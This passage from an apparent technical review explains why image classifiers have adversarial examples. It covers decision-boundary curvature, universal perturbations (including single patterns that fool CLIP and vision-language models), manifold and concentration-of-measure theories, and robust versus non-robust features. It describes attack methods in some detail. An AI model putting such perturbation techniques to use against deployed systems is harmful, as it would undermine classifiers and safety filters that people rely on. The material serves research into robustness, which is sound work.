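Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined. For the ordinary network, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. The boundary curved more where it separated an image from its own adversarial examples than where it separated two test images. It also curved much more within the near directions than within randomly chosen ones. This explains why the boundaries looked almost flat to Fawzi and colleagues, who looked along random directions.

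Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images and flattened it, most strongly close to the images. The training method affected distance and curvature more than the architecture or the accuracy on ordinary images did. Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes lay nearby. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a more even mix of wrong classes around its images for eight of the ten classes. The WideResNet did so for six of the ten, so this effect is less certain.

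Measuring curvature takes far more computation than measuring distance. The main results cover 50 images with ten directions each, and the check on the WideResNet covers only ten images with eight directions each. The researchers also replaced ReLU, the usual function that sets negative values to zero, with a smoother function, because curvature isn't defined at a sharp corner. The replacement had little effect on accuracy.

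### One perturbation for most images

Each perturbation so far was made for one image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would fool a network on most images. Their method starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would make it work. The method adds this change to the pattern and shrinks the result if it exceeds the allowed size. It repeats the pass through the set until the pattern fools the network on enough images.

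With each pixel value allowed to change by at most 10 steps out of 255 (an ℓ∞ limit), patterns computed from 10,000 images changed the answers of six ImageNet classifiers on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The patterns also transferred to other networks, and the one made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on at least 53% of images.

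Universal perturbations show that the boundaries near different images face related directions. One such pattern fooled a network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same size fooled it on 10%. If the directions were unrelated, a fixed pattern would have to be about as large as random noise to fool the network on most images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the common directions by computing the shortest adversarial perturbation for many images. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so each perturbation gives the boundary's orientation near that image. A small number of directions accounted for much of the variation among these perturbations. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of new images. This is well above 10% but well below 85%, so the shared orientation explains only part of the effect.

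*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) partly attributes the success of universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images, to the curvature of the decision boundary. If the boundaries near many images bend towards those images in the same direction, a short step in that direction can cross most of them. The researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the directions with the greatest average positive curvature. Random mixtures of a few of these directions fooled a small network on nearly 85% of new images. Random noise would have needed to be five times as large to do the same. Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero, so such directions are rare.

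Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in this line of work, which were published without derivations. The 85% figure is still strong evidence because it comes from directly testing whether the directions fool the network. It is also compatible with the negative average curvature that Paiton and colleagues found, since a boundary can bend away from an image on average but towards it in a few directions.

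The many shared directions make universal perturbations hard to remove. Further training on images with such perturbations reduced the success rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round the rate was 80.0%.

More recent work has extended universal perturbations to models that connect images with text. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues attacked CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. A single pattern that changed pixel values by at most 12 steps out of 255 fooled CLIP models that the researchers had not used to make it, as well as vision-language models that use CLIP to process images. The pattern worked better when they chose from a larger pool of models while making it, up to 64. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a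 text attack that puts the same replacement word into every caption.

### A boundary that clings to the data

None of this explains why the boundary passes so close to nearly every image. Tanay and Griffin proposed a tilted boundary as an explanation for linear classifiers, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed an explanation for deep networks.

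The thin region that natural images fill, called the manifold, can be pictured as a flat sheet of paper with photographs of cats and of guacamole scattered over it. According to Shamir and colleagues, a network's decision boundary is like a second sheet laid almost flat against the first, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the photographs. This second sheet dips slightly below each cat and rises slightly above each bowl of guacamole. The nearest guacamole photograph is far away across the paper, but the region that the network classifies as "guacamole" begins just underneath every cat.

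On this account, training first brings the boundary close to the whole sheet of images and then, more slowly, forms the dents. The network's accuracy depends only on its outputs on the sheet, so training can make the logits change steeply at right angles to it. Because the logits change steeply, shallow dents are enough to classify the training images correctly, but a tiny perturbation is also enough to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it moves the image off the sheet rather than towards real pictures of guacamole.

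The two phases are easy to see in small networks trained on points along a line or on a plane. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence for the two phases than the small networks provide, because the boundary was already quite near before training began.

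Shamir and colleagues also ran attacks that could move only along the sheet or only off it. They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. Attacks off the sheet needed perturbations only 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along it needed perturbations several times larger. At first sight this strongly supports the model. But the sheet has far fewer dimensions than the image, and the √(n/m) rule predicts a similar penalty for any random set of m directions:

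| Images | Dimensions of sheet and image | Measured penalty | Penalty predicted for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The penalty was larger than the prediction only on CIFAR-10. The angles follow the same pattern, since adversarial perturbations on MNIST and ImageNet were less perpendicular to the sheet than random vectors are. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier can handle it, but that doesn't explain ImageNet. These results fit the simpler claim in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that perturbations mostly leave the sheet because most directions do. The measurements are poor evidence that training specifically favours those directions.

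A mathematical result gives one reason why networks would be sensitive to changes that move an input off the sheet. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers small networks whose training data all lie in a flat subspace. Training changes each first-layer weight vector by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. This supports the idea that off-sheet directions are dangerous, but the danger comes from weights that training leaves unchanged, not from a useful steepness that training creates.

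Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether adversarial examples arise mainly from leaving the manifold of natural images. Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses artificial drawings for which the manifold and the correct labels are known. Keeping perturbations on the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors, although restricting an attacker to any small set of directions would remove some. In contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximate manifold of real images succeeded more often than attacks off it. If that approximation is sound, leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes an earlier study that also found adversarial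 examples on the manifold but treated them as ordinary mistakes by an imperfect classifier.

The dimpled manifold model also predicts that adversarial training should deepen the dents and force the boundary into sharper turns. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary did move away from the images, which fits deeper dents. But it also became flatter near them, which is hard to reconcile with sharper turns unless the dents also grew wider. Shamir and colleagues say the main thing their model doesn't explain is why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

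## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

In the explanations so far, the network is at fault, either because its weights let small changes add up or because its boundary lies too close to the data. In 2018, several research groups proposed that the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier.

Their arguments rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half of the space. The simplest case is a sphere of radius 1. Each of a random point's n coordinates is typically about 1/√n in size, which is also why a random direction points only slightly towards a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is therefore only about 0.018 above or below the equator. Almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator,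 however one tilts the sphere.

Suppose someone paints the northern half of a sphere red. On an ordinary sphere, 55% of the surface is red or within 0.1 of the red half. In 3,072 dimensions, less than one part in seven million of the surface is farther away than that. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, any other red pattern that covers half the sphere has at least as much of the surface in it or within 0.1 of it.

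If a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat", its other labels cover at least half. Nearly every point is then a short distance from a point that the classifier doesn't label "cat", whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial problem with a known right answer for every input. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on.

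A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet projected gradient descent, moving only along the inner sphere, found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. That is very close for this sphere, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lay exactly on the sphere, so they can't be explained as points outside the data distribution. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no adversarial examples.

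Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest mistake on the inner sphere can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the accuracy and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest mistake at most about 0.10 away on average. An error rate of one in ten million raises this to about 0.23. Making 100,000 times fewer mistakes therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. In 60 networks of three different designs, the measured distances were close to this limit, so these networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

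The limit applies only to classifiers that make mistakes, and this problem has a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its hidden units. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network makes no mistakes if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned coefficients in this range and had no adversarial examples. With one million training points, most of the coefficients were outside the range, but the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. On a typical point, the coefficients that were too high and those that were too low cancelled out. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by moving the point along the axes with the wrong coefficients.

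Real images differ from points on a sphere, which vary equally in every direction. Handwritten digits, for example, vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the MNIST digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. A classifier could in principle make all its mistakes inside that set. The nearest mistakes of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so geometry alone doesn't require mistakes to be that close.

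### A theorem about every classifier

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result that applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes. Each input is an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1, so the possible images form an n-dimensional cube. Each class has a probability density over this cube that peaks at U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class that occupies a smaller part has a higher U.

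Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With a probability of at least

P ≥ 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or changes its answer after some perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. (The exponent here includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction of a typo in the printed theorem.) The proof has three steps:

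1. The classifier's other answers fill at least half of the cube.
2. By concentration of measure, the points farther than ε from all those other answers fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.
3. The class has a density of at most U, so the probability that one of its images is among these safe points is at most U times their volume.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the volume of the safe points is at most 0.0432/6.283, or about 0.007, so P is at least 99.3%. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 has a root-mean-square change of 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 per number, or about 4.6 steps out of 255. The bound depends on ε and not on n, so it is the same for a photograph with 150,528 numbers, where the root-mean-square change is only about 0.7 steps.

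This example is less alarming than it sounds because, with U = 1, every possible image is equally likely, so the class consists almost entirely of random noise. A classifier that assigns only half of the cube to this class already gets half of the class's images wrong. In a more sensible example, two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so U = 2 and the bound is 98.6%, even for a perfect classifier. But crossing a perfect classifier's boundary also changes the correct answer, so the resulting images are not adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

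The theorem also limits only the total length of the perturbation, not how the attacker spreads it over the pixels. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, every image is within 0.5 of its boundary, but most images need a visible change to that pixel to cross it. For the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the bound is below zero even with U = 1, so it gives no guarantee at that budget.

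### Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube

The bound is only useful when U is small, and for real images U is likely to be enormous. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in an image stays within the same half of the range from 0 to 1 for every image in a class. The class then fits into a box with a volume of 1/2³⁰⁷², so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. The bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 26, a root-mean-square change of about 120 steps out of 255, which is too large to count as a small perturbation.

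Shafahi and colleagues recognised this and argued that the number of pixels matters less than how widely the images spread. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating each pixel doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier can be, as long as ε grows in proportion to the length of the image. They then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have about as many pixel values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 images are more varied, and their neighbouring pixels are less alike. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's budget and the norm.

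Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that some classifier resists all perturbations of ℓ2 norm ε, except on a share δ of the inputs. Then at least one class must have a share of at least 1 − δ of its images inside a set whose volume is at most

C·exp(−nε),

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

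Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have its own small set, and images of one class must rarely fall within 2ε of another class's set. Choosing the class whose set is nearest then gives a robust classifier, because an image that an attacker moves by ε is still closer to its own set than to any other.

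They also give an example on the sphere. One class lies in a small cap of radius 0.1, packed more and more densely towards the centre, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class's density rises without limit, so it has no peak and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply. A flat boundary along the edge of the cap is a good classifier. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can fool it only on the tenth of the first class that lies within 0.01 of the edge, and on almost none of the second.

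Human vision is a more obvious counterexample. A person looking at Szegedy and colleagues' altered photograph of a bus still sees a bus, so at least one classifier of natural images resists these perturbations. If human vision is robust in this sense, Pal and colleagues' theorem implies that natural images are localised.

Other researchers have estimated how much robustness concentration of measure allows on real data. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for the region where a classifier's unavoidable mistakes would have the fewest other images close to them. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found that concentration allows robust accuracy above 93%. An earlier search, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had given a figure of about 82%. A better search can only raise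 this figure, so concentration is unlikely to be the main reason why CIFAR-10 classifiers are easy to fool. However, Prescott and colleagues didn't build a classifier that reaches the limit, and a real one may be unable to confine its mistakes to such a region.

A robust classifier can also exist but be hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes learning problems in which enough examples would identify a robust classifier, but no "statistical-query" algorithm, which learns from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, can find it efficiently. A non-robust classifier for the same problems can be easy to learn. Pal and colleagues' result doesn't help find a robust classifier either. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out that the result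 gives no way to check whether real classes are well separated or to find the sets they occupy.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in subject as well as image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several sizes. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task was to identify the generator.

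To measure localisation, they found the smallest box that contained all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary. They calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, which is higher for smaller boxes. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, which means the geometric mean side length fell from about 0.45 to about 0.05. The other two collections followed the same pattern. With boxes this small, U is so large that Shafahi and colleagues' bound is below zero for any realistic attack.

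The exact values are uncertain. The seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers added flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies until they had at least 30,000 images per class. At 96 × 96, an image has 27,648 numbers, almost as many as there are images in a class. This can make the box look too thin in some directions, so part of the increase in λ may come from the method. Such an error is unlikely to change the conclusion about the bound, which was already useless at 32 × 32.

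Larger images were easier to attack, though they should have been harder if localisation were all that mattered. The researchers trained 192 networks, using four architectures with ordinary training and three defences, and attacked each one with the smallest perturbation they could find. The table shows the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in steps out of 255, that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images. The targeted figures are averages over all target classes.

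| Images | Untargeted, 64 × 64 | Untargeted, 400 × 400 | Targeted, 64 × 64 | Targeted, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

"Easier" refers to the change per pixel. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, and the total ℓ2 norm of the untargeted perturbations rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. These results lie between two simpler cases. If only the theorem's geometry mattered, the total norm would have stayed the same and the change per pixel would have fallen about sixfold. If the larger images had merely repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the best possible classifier would have been just as hard to fool per pixel.

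The extra change needed to force a particular wrong answer also shrank as image resolution rose. For the seeds, a targeted attack needed 6.3 more steps per pixel than an untargeted one at 64 × 64, but only 0.8 more at 400 × 400. The ratio between the two fell for the seeds and the food but not for the AI-generated pictures, where the perturbations were so small that the researchers consider the ratio unreliable.

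Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that geometry could produce this effect. If the target answer fills at least a share V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra ℓ2 distance of only about √(ln(1/V)/π) to reach it. For V = 1/1,000, this is about 1.5, however many pixels the image has. Spread over all the pixels, this distance is 3.4 steps per pixel at 64 × 64 and about half a step at 400 × 400. But this theorem also requires U to be small, so it can't explain the measurements any better than the untargeted version.

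The cause of the trend is therefore uncertain. The theorems predict it, but it appears in real images even though they don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Localisation doesn't guarantee robustness, and the researchers couldn't measure how well separated the classes are. Each image size also needed its own network, so the networks differed as well as the images. A network trained on larger images may rely on fine details that shrinking removes, and those details may be easy to alter.

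The architecture could also be responsible. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, using an isoperimetric inequality for rotations in high-dimensional space. Because the randomness is in the network rather than the images, high dimension can lead to adversarial examples even if the images are localised. The proof does not establish whether the same thing happens in trained networks.

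### Everything a network calls a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the important dimension is that of the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, not that of the images or the space around them. This manifold is the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class a probability above 0.9. For "cat", it includes photographs of cats, but also many images that look like noise to people.

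To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that makes "cat" more probable. They keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, and stop when the probability exceeds 0.9. They then measure the spread of up to a million such images with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If they vary equally in all D directions, it is D.

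For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, showed a similar gap. Its figure was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

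Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre in the cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072.

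They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and the search had to move farther from the noise to reach their "cat" regions. A few of the images found for the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, around 80 to 140. Participation ratio also correlated with robust accuracy and distance on ImageNet.

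### What the 3,060 dimensions measure

The "cat" region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, however robust, so the participation ratio can't be its dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input. If an image has a "cat" probability of 0.95, every image close enough to it, in any direction, has a probability above 0.9. The region also has all 3,072 dimensions for people, who still see a cat after a tiny change in any direction. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, and people would recognise a cat in far more images than the collection contains.

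The participation ratio instead measures how widely the search's end points are spread, which depends on where the search starts. For N images of pure random noise with D numbers each, the expected participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million CIFAR-sized images, that is 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. The same calculation gives about 131,000 for images with 150,528 numbers, and Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for an ordinary ImageNet network. So the high figures may be left over from the starting noise. An ordinary network becomes confident after a small change, so the search stops while the end points are still nearly as spread out as the noise. With a robust network, the search has to go farther, and the end points become more alike.

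If this is right, the short distance causes the high participation ratio, rather than the reverse, and starting the search from plain grey images might give very different figures. The experiments are still good evidence that an ordinary network's "cat" region lies close to almost any noise image, but they do little to explain why.

The ellipsoid model has a similar problem, because the distance it predicts depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but the formula still puts its average squared distance from a random point at about 468. Even the squared distance of 50 in the simulation corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 7, whereas Paiton and colleagues fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image using perturbations with a norm of 0.5.

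The evidence from the 18 networks is also correlational. Adversarial training could move the decision boundary away from the images and, as a side effect, change where the search ends. None of these networks was trained specifically to lower the participation ratio. Training a network to do this and checking whether its robust accuracy rises would be a more direct test.

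## Learned features that perturbations exploit

Geometric explanations do not identify what a perturbation changes in an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it changes patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small perturbation.

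"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

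Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph is on average 0.01 higher for cats than for dogs, but varies independently by about 0.1 from one photograph to the next. A single number is almost useless for telling the two apart. The average of all 3,072 varies by only 0.1/√3,072 ≈ 0.002, so a threshold halfway between the classes classifies more than 99% of photographs correctly. But lowering every number in a cat photograph by 0.01, less than three steps out of 255, makes its average typical of a dog. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here the classifier's weights reflect a real difference between cats and dogs.

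### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain useful features by training a network on them:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as replacing each class with the next one in the list.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network gives it the new label.
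4. Store the perturbed image with its new label. A picture of a bird might now have the label "cat", and to a person it simply looks mislabelled.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy in the last step for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
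|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of the CIFAR-10 images right. When the new labels are random, the visible object doesn't help predict them, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The fixed rule is a harder test because the visible object predicts the wrong answer. If every training image labelled "cat" shows a bird, a network that learns to recognise the birds will call ordinary birds cats. A network that relied only on visible objects would get almost every test image wrong. The accuracy was 43.7%, so the perturbations towards "cat" must have contained something also found in real cat photographs.

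Shared features would also explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given ordinary training instead.

They then tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to a chosen training image. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these filtered images produced a network with some robustness.

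That robustness is modest. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and attacked the networks with changes of up to 3 steps out of 255 per pixel value. The network trained on filtered images got 42.2% right, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8 steps, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues think the new network had rebuilt non-robust features from the filtered images. When they used it to filter the data again, the results looked much like those from an ordinary network. The training data therefore affect robustness, but filtering them doesn't control which features the next network learns.

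### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The perturbations in the relabelling experiment might also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a slight blue tint in an image pushed towards "plane". Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random labels. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible object in those images is a much stronger cue and would lead the model to the wrong answer.

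Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature at all. The method attacks one CIFAR-10 network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. In symbols, it minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y),

where L is the usual loss, f is the network under attack, t is the wrong answer, y is the correct one, and the f_i are the other ten networks. With changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. But only 0.8% of its adversarial examples produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

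Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The column for shifted labels gives the share of ordinary test images that the new network labelled by applying the rule to the visible object, for example by calling a bird a cat.

| Attack used to make the training images | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ budget | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget | 2.5% | 75.9% |
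| Ordinary, ℓ2 budget | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible objects and almost nothing about the correct labels. Even with ordinary attacks, the non-robust features outweighed the visible objects only under the ℓ2 budget.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no non-robust features. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that simply tells black from white can resist very large perturbations. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by about 1/200 of the distance between black and white then reversed almost every answer. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability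 came from fitting the wrong labels.

In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist but said they had never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Their argument requires only that some do, since removing the bugs would not eliminate those. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other models and that models trained on them learn nothing useful, which fits their explanation of transfer.

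Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. For every successful attack on a network, they ran the original and altered images through four other networks, trained in the same way from different starting weights, and compared the average outputs. They divided the difference by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks' average output also shifts from one class to the other, while a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

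| Budget per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Perturbations often exploit bugs when the budget is tiny, but they exploit mainly features that networks share as the budget grows. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs, but changing the shared features still took a perturbation of about 0.013 per pixel value, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised the required perturbation to 0.051.

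Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. The score only measures whether similar networks react alike, which they might do because they share an architecture and training method. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a useful pattern in the data than the relabelling experiment is.

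### Features that help with labels and little else

If non-robust features carry real information about images, they should also be useful to networks that learn without labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with three label-free methods: contrastive learning, which brings together the activations for different versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. They trained networks on images filtered to keep only the features used by an ordinary classifier, or only those used by an adversarially trained one. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

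On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 when the network learned from labels but only 0.141 when it learned by removing noise. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that had learned in different ways.

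Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The experiment supports this, but "not real" in their title overstates the finding. A pattern that predicts labels on new photographs is real in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined, even if it does little to help a network fill in a missing patch. A faint pattern hardly affects the error in that task, so training does little to make the network learn it.

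*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a perturbation can exploit a network's response to whiskers without adding anything a person would recognise as whiskers.

### More features than dimensions

How easily an attacker can exploit a feature may also depend on how the network stores it. Researchers often model a layer's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength. A layer with d dimensions can have at most d perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18 computes logits for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000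 tokens from 4,096.

If each direction has length 1 and the network reads out feature j along its own direction, the result is

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i),

where h is the layer's activations and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference. It is usually small because only a few features are active in any one input, but an attacker can activate a combination that ordinary inputs never contain.

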